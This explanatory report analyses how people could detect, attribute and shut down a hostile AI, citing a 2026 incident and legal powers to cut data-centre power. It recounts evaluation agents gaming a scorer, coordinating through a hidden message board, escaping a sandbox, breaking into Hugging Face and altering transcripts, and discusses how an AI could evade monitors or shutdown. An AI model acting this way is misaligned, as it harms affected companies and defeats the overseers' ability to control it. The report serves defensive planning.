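# What humanity could do with time bought against a hostile AI

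## What a delay window is and what a use of it requires

A hostile AI is an AI system that operates outside human control and works against attempts to stop it. Many writers call it a rogue AI. The wider term, loss of control, covers any situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Most research on the danger is about prevention, and much less deals with what people should do once prevention has failed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that most of the directly relevant work appeared within a year of his own paper. Some defences might slow a highly capable hostile AI but would not stop it, and the delay helps only if people can do something useful before the AI recovers.

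Suppose an AI company discovers that one of its models has copied its own weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, onto servers the company does not own. The running copies rent or hijack more computers and copy themselves again. Cloud providers have tightened their checks on new customers, and the company has cancelled every password the model could have seen. Nobody has stopped the system yet, but these measures have increased the time it needs to set up a new copy from hours to days.

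The delay window is the time between the first detectable sign of a hostile AI and the point after which people can no longer stop it. The window opens when that sign appears, such as an odd bill or a large outgoing transfer, even if nobody notices it, so slow monitoring uses up time in the window rather than delaying its start. The end is harder to place because no alarm would mark it. People responding to the emergency would have to estimate how long they had, and a sensible plan would assume the shortest time in that estimate.

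There may be no window at all. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and only the first kind calls for a response plan. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly separates "bounded" loss of control, which is difficult but not impossible to contain, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction. Gruetzemacher thinks the literature is thin partly because people assume that nobody could manage a loss-of-control incident, a view for which he cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The value of extra days depends heavily on how capable the system is when it first gets out. They are probably worth nothing against a system that can outthink every response from its first hour, but they could be worth a lot against something closer to the systems that exist in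 2026.

### Containment, eradication and recovery

Containment means stopping the system from acting or spreading further. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, a contained AI may survive as long as it cannot operate freely. Eradication, which he calls threat neutralization, means removing every working copy so that people can safely lift the containment. Recovery means restoring services damaged by the AI or by the response to it. The terms come from ordinary computer security, where the incident-handling guide from NIST, the US standards institute, puts these three steps after detection and analysis.

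If engineers cut the network cable to a room full of infected servers, they have contained whatever is running there, but if they plug it back in while one working copy remains, they are roughly where they started. A delay is weaker than containment, eradication or recovery, because a delayed AI is still acting and spreading. Containment without eradication amounts to a second, longer delay, during which people go without the services that stay switched off.

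### The timing condition

A use of the delay works only if it fits inside the window:

time to detect + time to decide + time to execute < delay window

Detection runs from the first sign of a problem until somebody understands what the sign means. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, said in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that the time engineers need to notice a problem and grasp its severity is a better measure of human oversight than charts of AI progress. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. Hugging Face was quicker and disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16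 July, while OpenAI admitted its own role on 21 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI was best placed to switch the agents off, but it needed about eight days from the start of the intrusion just to notice that something was wrong.

Deciding to respond also takes time. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds in the AI industry's safety frameworks for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher adds that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. A circuit breaker, a stop prepared in advance that acts automatically when a set limit is passed, cuts the decision time to almost nothing, but it will sometimes be triggered by a false alarm.

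Execution lasts until the measure takes effect, which can be long after somebody gives the order. For example, a software fix is still being executed if half the world's machines have yet to install it.

The sum slightly overstates the time a response needs, because the steps can overlap. Engineers can prepare a shutdown while officials debate whether to order it. But some defences slow the responders too. Restrictions on network traffic that make it harder for an AI to copy itself may also make it harder to send out a fix. A defence that makes the window four times as long doesn't help if it also makes every step of the response take four times as long.

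### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hostile AI starts as one copy and doubles its number every 12 hours. After seven days it has doubled 14 times, which makes 2^14, or 16,384, copies. If defences stretch the doubling time to 48 hours, it doubles only three and a half times in seven days and reaches about 11 copies.

Suppose also that nobody can stop the AI once it has more than 16,384 copies, and that the first detectable sign appears with the first copy. The window is then seven days without the defences and 28 days with them. If detection takes three days, the decision two and execution four, the response takes nine days. That is two days too long without the defences, but leaves 19 days to spare with them.

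On this model, the window equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings the AI needs. If each doubling takes four times as long, the window is four times as long. Raising the number of copies the AI needs fourfold adds only two doublings, which take one day at the faster rate. Slowing the growth therefore gains far more time than raising the number of copies at which the AI becomes unstoppable.

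Slower growth also makes removal easier. If the copies double every 12 hours, responders would have to delete half of them every 12 hours to hold the number steady. With a doubling time of 48 hours, they would have to delete only about 16% every 12 hours. Incomplete removal is risky in either case. If responders delete 99% of 16,384 copies and then lift the defences, the remaining 164 will grow back to 16,384 in a little over three days.

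### Where the example breaks

The arithmetic assumes an endless supply of computers, but real networks have a limited number. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a self-copying program that ran open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on the machines it had taken over. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4. The researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose, so the result shows that such spread is possible but gives little idea of its speed elsewhere. The size of the network did set a limit, since the worm could not spread beyond those 33 machines.

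If only 1,000 suitable computers exist in the invented example, and growth slows in the standard way as they fill up, the fast AI holds about 940 after a week instead of 16,384. The slowed AI still holds about 11. The delay is still valuable, but the ceiling shrinks the gap between the two cases from a factor of about 1,400 to about 80.

The ceiling depends on how large a computer the model needs. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that current models are so large that their covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Anthropic's experiments of October 2026 suggest one way it could change. The company tested whether small models could find poorly secured household devices, such as Android TV boxes, and copy themselves onto them, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.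 Models with under 30 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights) managed the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Stronger models completed it, but in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some of the security steps. Anthropic expects such systems to spread slowly, but across a very large number of machines and with no central point at which to switch them off. The doubling time would then be long and the ceiling high, which is roughly when a delay window is long but hard to use.

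The example also fails if the AI hides. One dormant copy on a forgotten server does not double, so a defence that slows doubling has no effect on it. It may also give off no further signs. The responders see the count fall to zero, conclude that they have won, and lift the defences. Delay helps the AI in this case, because each quiet week makes the precautions look less necessary.

An AI also doesn't need many copies to do harm. The July intrusion at Hugging Face ended days before OpenAI noticed anything, and by then the agents had exposed some private data and internal credentials. If the target had been a payment system or a chemical plant, a limit on copying would have been irrelevant. For such targets, the useful delays are those that slow the harmful act itself, such as a bank's overnight hold on large transfers.

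Finally, the example keeps the doubling time fixed for a week, but a hostile AI would be looking for a way around whatever had slowed it. A delay that depends on an obstacle the AI can study is therefore probably shorter than it looks on the first day. If the AI finds a way around after three days, it will have doubled one and a half times by then and will double eight more times in the remaining four days. It would end the week with about 724 copies, when the responders had planned for 11.

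### Six tests for a use of the time

A use of the delay must fit inside the window, but that alone is not enough. Shutting down computers, cutting networks, patching software and deleting copies must each pass all of the same six tests.

1. Is there a known target? Responders need to know which machines, accounts or copies of the weights to act on. "Every computer that might be infected" is a target only for the bluntest measures.
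2. Does somebody have the authority? A named person must hold the legal power to give the order and must be within reach when it counts. In the United States, a proposed Kill Switch Act would oblige the leading AI companies to build a rapid shutdown mechanism and would let the Department of Homeland Security use it, but the bill had stalled by September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).
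3. Does a mechanism exist, and does it work? Companies can turn off individual servers. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out, though, powerful AI systems run across many computers at once, and there is no single plug to pull. The Indian Express adds that data centres have robust backup systems to preserve their workloads through an outage, which is the opposite of what an emergency shutdown needs.
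4. Is it fast enough? This is the timing condition, applied to the particular measure and to the shortest window that seems plausible.
5. Does it still work once the opponent adapts? A measure can succeed against the system as it behaves today and fail against the same system after it has seen the measure once, or has read the plan. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them, so for most measures the honest answer here is a guess.
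6. Would people accept the cost? If no minister or chief executive would dare give the order, the measure is not really available. The cost has to include false alarms. Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb, which he builds into three classes of response, is that the damage from the incident should be about as large as the damage the measure itself would do before anyone uses it.

A longer window helps with some of these more than others. A few extra days can be enough to identify a target or finish a slow measure, but they will not be enough for a legislature to grant a new legal power or for someone to install a switch that doesn't exist yet. Months might be, so the length of the delay determines what kind of use is worth considering.

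### Four kinds of hostile AI

The answers also depend on the opponent. Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, into four cases by how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure that people rely on. The labels in quotation marks are his.

| Case | Capability | Entrenchment | Description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
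| Nuisance system ("nuisance rogue") | Low | Low | Resists shutdown and could do real harm, but lacks the skill or access to be hard to contain |
| Recently escaped system ("self-exfiltration window") | High | Low | Has just gained independence, has no backup infrastructure yet, and still depends on computers that people can identify |
| Swarm of modest agents ("ARA swarm", for autonomous replicating agents) | Low to moderate | High | Many self-copying agents across cloud servers and consumer devices, each unsophisticated, together hard to eradicate |
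| Entrenched capable system ("rogue AI") | High | High | Anticipates countermeasures, may control money or physical assets, and actively resists |

Switching off one data centre would have a different effect in each case. The nuisance system is probably only in that data centre, so switching it off ends the incident. This may work just as well against the recently escaped system, provided that somebody does it within days or perhaps hours. Against the swarm it fails however quickly it is done, because there is no single target; it removes a small fraction of the agents and the rest carry on. The entrenched system will have expected the shutdown and will have copies elsewhere. It may also have made itself part of services that a hospital or a power company cannot do without, so the shutdown could disrupt those services and still fail to stop the system.

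Fixing the software flaws through which copies spread does little against a capable system that already has the computers it needs and will have set up backups within days, but it is much more promising against a swarm. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that patching and isolating machines still broke the spread of the worm that Guan and colleagues built.

The four cases come from reasoning about what could happen, not from recorded incidents, and the evidence for them is uneven. Nobody has observed the entrenched capable system. The swarm has the most laboratory support. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that current open-weight models can break into simple targets and copy themselves there, but that an AI acting on its own initiative would face further barriers, which may not last. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made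 a forecast that goes far beyond these results. IBTimes UK quotes him as writing that within six to twelve months, a swarm like July's but more capable could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

A recently escaped system becomes an entrenched one if it has time to set up backups. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. The purpose of a delay against a recently escaped system is therefore to keep its computers few and identifiable for as long as possible.

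Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, so his table assumes that responders know which case they are in. On the first day they may well not know, because one unexplained process on a rented server is consistent with all four cases. If they mistake a capable system for a nuisance, they waste the few days in which they could have found all of it. They may also make the opposite mistake and cut off services to millions of people to stop a system that its developer could easily have switched off.

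## Recognising the emergency and locating the system

Part of the delay window passes before any response begins, because people have to work out that there is an emergency and where it is coming from. Suppose an engineer at a hosting company sees that one rented machine sent out far more data than usual overnight. The customer may have been running a backup, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service may have broken in, or an AI system may be acting on its own. The engineer can switch off that machine, but any larger response depends on four tasks.

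Somebody has to notice the anomaly and not dismiss it as noise. Somebody has to attribute it to an AI rather than to a state or criminals, and ideally establish whose AI it is. People also have to judge how serious it is and find the hardware the system is running on. Different organisations often hold the evidence for these tasks, and they have no particular reason to share it with each other.

### The Hugging Face incident as a measured case

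The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the best measurements so far of how long these tasks take, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published dated accounts. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes, sealed environments without direct internet access. The agents could still reach a shared internal store of software packages.

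Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and agents given an impossible one tended to look for ways to cheat. They used the package store as a message board and then, through flaws in its software, as a route to the internet. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack. The figures for the agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which sent two staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days.

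The table combines OpenAI's dates with those in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
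| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it had detected earlier that week |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
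| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | An alert came at 12:03; responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | The two companies matched stolen credentials, and OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

OpenAI noticed the problem eight days after the break-in, but its staff had seen signs of it much earlier. The internal team had seen forbidden internet access about 54 days before the alert of 19 July, and on-call staff had examined the agents' behaviour 22 days before it. The delay window was therefore open from late May at the latest, more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Extra time would probably have helped OpenAI very little. It already had weeks, and it didn't use them because nobody with the power to stop the tests had understood what the signs meant.

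### Alerts that people saw and misjudged

The 27 June alert was for a port sweep, a scan across many machines for services that accept connections. Responders got the facts mostly right. They traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue. They had misjudged the severity of what they saw, and more sensors would not have corrected that. The mistake is understandable, because a port sweep is roughly what people expect to see during a hacking test.

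The outage in early July gave OpenAI a second chance to recognise the emergency. This time the responders found unauthorised accounts and treated the matter as a security incident, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not grasp that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. Other staff had made that connection eight days earlier. OpenAI rebuilt the store and restarted its tests, and the agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

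OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate already knowing how the attack unfolded. METR did not check the estimate, because its work did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes. The estimate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flagged every run would have caught this one too.

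A day's warning would have been valuable if staff had acted on it. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. But on 27 June staff had two weeks' warning and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that they cannot clear as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This requirement probably matters more than the better monitor.

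Chain-of-thought monitoring also relies on agents writing down what they intend. The July agents did so openly, but a system working against its overseers might not, and it might also tamper with the records. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says no tampering it observed reached the logs its monitors read. Both statements may be true, but nobody outside the company has reconciled them.

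Anthropic published figures on its own monitoring in a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios, the company ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitor ten times each. The monitor missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight of them all ten times. Anthropic had designed these attacks specially, so the monitor may catch ordinary misbehaviour more often, but the designed attacks seem the fairer comparison for a capable hostile AI.

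### Warning indicators

A government cannot tell from monitoring inside one company whether the general danger is rising. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning system for this, modelled on the way intelligence agencies watch for an approaching attack. They wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, after four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, further interviews and two crisis exercises. They distinguish an indicator, a behaviour that would in theory signal loss of control, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The table compares their seven indicators with the July incident, which happened five months after they published.

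| Indicator | Meaning | July 2026 incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply | Partly: agents planned ways to cheat and to hide it from the scorer |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control | Yes: the message board |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | Partly: agents tried to fool the automated scorer, with little sign of attempts aimed at human reviewers |
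| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Unclear: agents created lasting accounts, apparently to finish their tasks |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, computers or data beyond what people have allowed | Yes: credentials and other companies' machines |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal that succeeded in training | Probably: OpenAI found that training had rewarded some kinds of cheating |
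| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated deployment | Unclear: the probing of systems increased during training, before any deployment |

The framework also has warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, at which control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work. The July incident is hard to place on this scale. The agents were running inside a controlled evaluation, and Level 1 is for behaviour that appears only in research settings. Yet the damage was to another company's live service, and the case combined at least three indicators with attempts at concealment and measurable harm, which are marks of Level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had assumed that tests are separate from live deployments, which stops being true when an agent breaks out of a test. An official using the scale on 20 July could have defended either level.

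A more practical limit is that the indicators describe how models behave over months, so they can help a government decide whether to prepare but are much less help in deciding whether a particular alert is an emergency. A port sweep, a failed server and some unusual requests to an identity service set off the investigations at OpenAI. Any of these could have come from an ordinary intruder, and the server could also have failed by chance.

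### False alarms and late alarms

Odd signals are too common for a company to stop everything at the first one, though July might seem to teach that lesson. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs 20,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 200. That makes 100 false alarms a day. If one run in 200,000 is dangerous and the monitor always catches it, a real alarm arrives about every ten days, after about 1,000 false ones. At 30 minutes each, the false alarms take up 50 hours of staff time a day, and reviewers come to expect every alarm to be harmless. A stricter threshold for raising alarms would remove most of this work, but it would also miss more real cases. A hostile AI could exploit the problem by avoiding behaviour that triggers the monitor, or by causing so many alarms that people stop paying attention.

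Whether to act on a doubtful alarm depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, C the cost of responding to a false one, and L the extra loss from ignoring a real one. Ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of p × L, and responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Responding is therefore better when

p > C / (C + L)

In the invented company, about one alarm in 1,000 is real, so p is 0.1%. If pausing a run costs $10,000 and ignoring a real case costs $50 million, the threshold is 0.02%, and the company should pause on every alarm. If cutting off a region's internet on a false alarm costs $5 billion and ignoring a real case costs $50 billion, responders need to be about 9% sure before they do it. Cheap and reversible measures can start almost at once, while expensive ones have to wait for better evidence, which uses up the time available to act.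 The formula becomes useless when the possible loss is human extinction, because nearly any alarm would then justify drastic action, and no institution could keep that up for a week.

False alarms can also hamper the defence directly. When Hugging Face's staff began analysing the attack, they submitted the attacker's commands to leading commercial models. The models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

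A late alarm also does harm, as 19 July showed on a small scale. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first order to stop the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also broke out of a container onto the host machine and created an administrator account. The damage may grow faster than the delay, because each new credential could give access to several more systems.

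### Attributing the attack

Hugging Face recognised quickly that it was dealing with an AI. Its own detection system used language models to sort security signals. Its staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours a reconstruction that would normally have taken days. The activity had a distinctive pattern of thousands of small actions spread across many short-lived sandboxes. In a later timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July.

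On 16 July the staff still did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether someone had stripped the safeguards from a commercial model or used an open-weight one. They reported the attack to the police, as they would have done with a human intruder. OpenAI contacted them the next day as a worried customer.

The answer came on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, through luck as much as method. OpenAI was investigating what looked like a separate problem on its own systems when it found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored on an outside account. It asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own incident, and its evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Each company had held part of the answer for days. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone on 19 July,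 the companies might have taken much longer to find the link.

Working out why the agents broke in took longer still. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had done it to obtain the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that they seemed to have done it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The difference would matter to anyone predicting what the agents might do next. METR had more than a thousand transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

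Opinions on severity also differed after the facts were known. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented but attributed the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of events. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. According to The Decoder, METR has said that fully investigating such an incident, including whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions, could take weeks or months. Anyone facing a short window would have to act on a provisional judgement long before such an investigation was complete.

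### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Attribution matters more when governments are responding. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, which had two turns, participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis.

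In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

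The participants' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including steps to prevent Chinese moves in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They saw that a president could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close help in the same week. Blaming the wrong attacker would lose time and could turn the most important partner into an enemy.

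Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, and settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps save time because they can begin before attribution is complete. But not knowing whether more attacks were coming also pushed participants towards more aggressive measures. They wanted a way to trace an AI agent quickly to its origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also noted that the government would depend on private companies for most of the evidence.

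An exercise like this can show which questions people ask first, which facts their decisions depend on, and which plans they look for and don't find. In every run, their decisions depended on attribution. The exercise cannot show how likely the scenario is or whether a proposed measure would work. It is also weak evidence about what a real president would do, because by RAND's count 33 of the 50 participants across the four runs were analysts, and only the last run consisted entirely of current or former officials. It does not measure how long attribution takes, because RAND gave participants the answer at the start of the second turn. In July 2026, attribution took nine days, with one attacker, one main victim and two companies willing to talk to each other.

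### Finding the hardware

Once OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, it also knew roughly where they were. They had not copied themselves to other companies' computers, and OpenAI could stop them by stopping the tests. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another saved version of the model still in light use. OpenAI owned all the machines and had every reason to look, so its difficulty suggests that few organisations could say at short notice where every copy of a model is running.

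Hugging Face could see much less. The agents had sent their instructions and collected their results through ordinary public web services, so Hugging Face's records pointed mainly to intermediaries. Tracing such traffic to a physical machine usually requires records from each intermediary in turn, and those records may be in different countries or no longer exist. In July, OpenAI's own records provided a shortcut. No developer would have such records for an escaped copy running on stolen or anonymously rented machines, which is one reason some researchers want AI chips that report their location.

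The search also depends on what kind of system has escaped. Investigators could plausibly find a recently escaped system within days by checking bills, power use and data transfers. If the system were a swarm running on household devices, responders might learn to recognise its traffic and estimate its size, but they could identify only some of the machines, and any shutdown would have to start with those.

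## Shutting down the computers it runs on

An AI model can act only while chips are running it. If responders know which machines those are and can switch them off, it hardly matters how clever the model is. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, consider shutting a model down relatively straightforward while it is still confined to data centres (*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, 2025). Most of the difficulty is in getting somebody to give the order in time and making sure that the machines really stop.

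Switching a machine off contains the AI but doesn't delete it, because the weights stay on the machine's disk. Servers often restart their programs automatically when the power comes back, so the AI may start again without doing anything itself. Someone has to keep the machines off, or remove the disks, until engineers have erased every copy.

### Five ways to stop a machine

People can stop a computer at several levels, from a single program to the electricity supply of a whole district. The times in the table are rough estimates for staff who have prepared and already know their target.

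| Action | Who acts | Likely time | What keeps running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End the AI's processes | The developer | Minutes | Copies on machines that the developer doesn't control |
| Suspend accounts | A cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Accounts that nobody has linked to the AI, and copies at other providers |
| Switch off machines or a whole site | The data centre's operator | Hours, or days if a court has to order it | Copies at other sites |
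| Cut the electricity supply | A utility or grid operator | Minutes to throw the switch, but much longer to settle who may order it | Machines with batteries, generators or turbines on site |
| Destroy the equipment | A state's police or armed forces | Hours to days | Copies and backups elsewhere |

Ending an agent's process is a more reliable way to stop it than typing a command, which the model may ignore. The machine's operating system ends the process, and the model can't block this unless it has taken over the operating system too. In early 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched her own AI agent delete her emails in bulk. According to Fortune (2026), it ignored her repeated commands, and she had to cut it off by force. The agents in the July incident got partway to taking over an operating system when they created an administrator account on one of OpenAI's host machines.

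Software for ending processes already exists. Axios reports that MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. The switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the command works even if the agent tries to evade it, but blocking known credentials presumably misses any that the agent has obtained in secret. Deciding to use such a tool can also take much longer than using it, as it did at OpenAI on 19 July. OpenAI now wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

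A cloud provider, which rents out computers, can suspend an account without getting the developer's consent or understanding the model. But it has to know which accounts the AI is using, and a hostile AI would have good reason to spread itself across several names and providers. If the AI is working inside a legitimate customer's account, the provider would have to cut off a client whose bills and paperwork look normal.

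The building's operator controls the power to the machines. Many sites are colocation centres, where different customers keep equipment in the same building, and the operator can usually cut power to one customer's machines without affecting the others. A utility can only disconnect the whole building or the whole district.

A false alarm does far less harm if the operator shuts down the computers than if the utility cuts the power. Under the rule for doubtful alarms, the operator can therefore act on weaker evidence, and usually earlier.

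A state could also bomb or sabotage the machines. It would rarely need to do this at home, because police who can get into a building can unplug the machines inside. Destruction is mainly useful against a site in a country whose government refuses to help, and attacking there could start a war. A false alarm would also do much more harm than if the machines had only been unplugged, since nobody can switch a bombed data centre back on. The attack might also destroy the records of where the AI had gone next.

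Responders would save time by starting every measure at once instead of waiting for each to fail before trying the next. If the developer needs two hours, the cloud provider a day and a court four days, going through them in turn takes more than five days. If lawyers start on the first morning, they can have the court order after four days, and if the developer succeeds first, only the lawyers' work on the order is wasted.

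### When cutting the power would be most useful

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what US officials could do if they concluded tomorrow that an AI had escaped and that they had to cut its electricity. The white paper, published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on 28 October, found that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the power quickly.

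The white paper sets out six possible responses in escalating order. The first is monitoring, and the second is voluntary disconnection from networks and the cancelling of credentials. In the third, the developer shuts down the model, and in the fourth, the operator shuts down the site. The fifth is forced disconnection from networks. The sixth is disconnection from the electricity grid, which comes last because it is the most costly and least precise response.

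In a minor incident the developer would stop its own model, and if civilisation were threatened officials might disregard the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues therefore concentrate on the cases in between, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and no developer can shut it down.

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It begins to extract payments that it presents as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than defenders do.

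The less drastic responses fail. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent gives it false logs. Nobody can cancel all the agent's credentials because it has created new ones under the firm's verified billing account, and no complete list exists. The developer's licence covers what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines. The data centre's operator could still act, but Colgan and colleagues note that an operator may be unwilling, out of reach or compromised.

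They give four reasons why cutting the power might become necessary. The developer may refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to act. The AI may have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost. All four are very unlikely to happen together by chance, but a capable AI could bring them about by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it. Colgan and colleagues expect an adversarial system to try this.

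Their example is still favourable, because the hardware is in a known building and the agent stays there. They accept that shutting down the computers is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere before people can detect it and issue an order. They also point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run an escaped AI are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

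### The law and the courts

Colgan and colleagues describe five ways an order to cut the power could fail. These include difficulty finding the agent's hardware, backup power on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They also say the agent may have access to computers outside US jurisdiction, which no American utility supplies with power.

The US energy secretary has wide emergency powers, but it is unclear whether they include cutting off a data centre's electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* explains that Section 202(c) of the 1935 act gives the Department of Energy broad discretion to order almost any temporary change to the operation of the electricity system. But the section lists actions like connecting facilities and generating, delivering and transmitting electricity. A government lawyer could argue that control over delivery includes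 stopping it, while a data centre's lawyer could reply that Congress meant the power to be used to keep electricity flowing.

The department's past use of the section supports the data centre's lawyer. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, says it has generally used these orders to let power stations run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps (Spotlight PA, 2026). Even orders to keep plants running end up in court. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes litigation over an order that kept a Michigan coal plant open, including a dispute about who should pay for the losses. An order to cut off power to a large company would probably bring a lawsuit the same day.

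State officials have emergency powers too. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* notes that many state laws let a governor commandeer private property once a disaster is declared, and that they often define disasters broadly to include man-made events. A governor might be able to take over a data centre on that basis. But legislatures wrote many of these laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, so the governor's lawyers would have to work out during the emergency what the laws allow.

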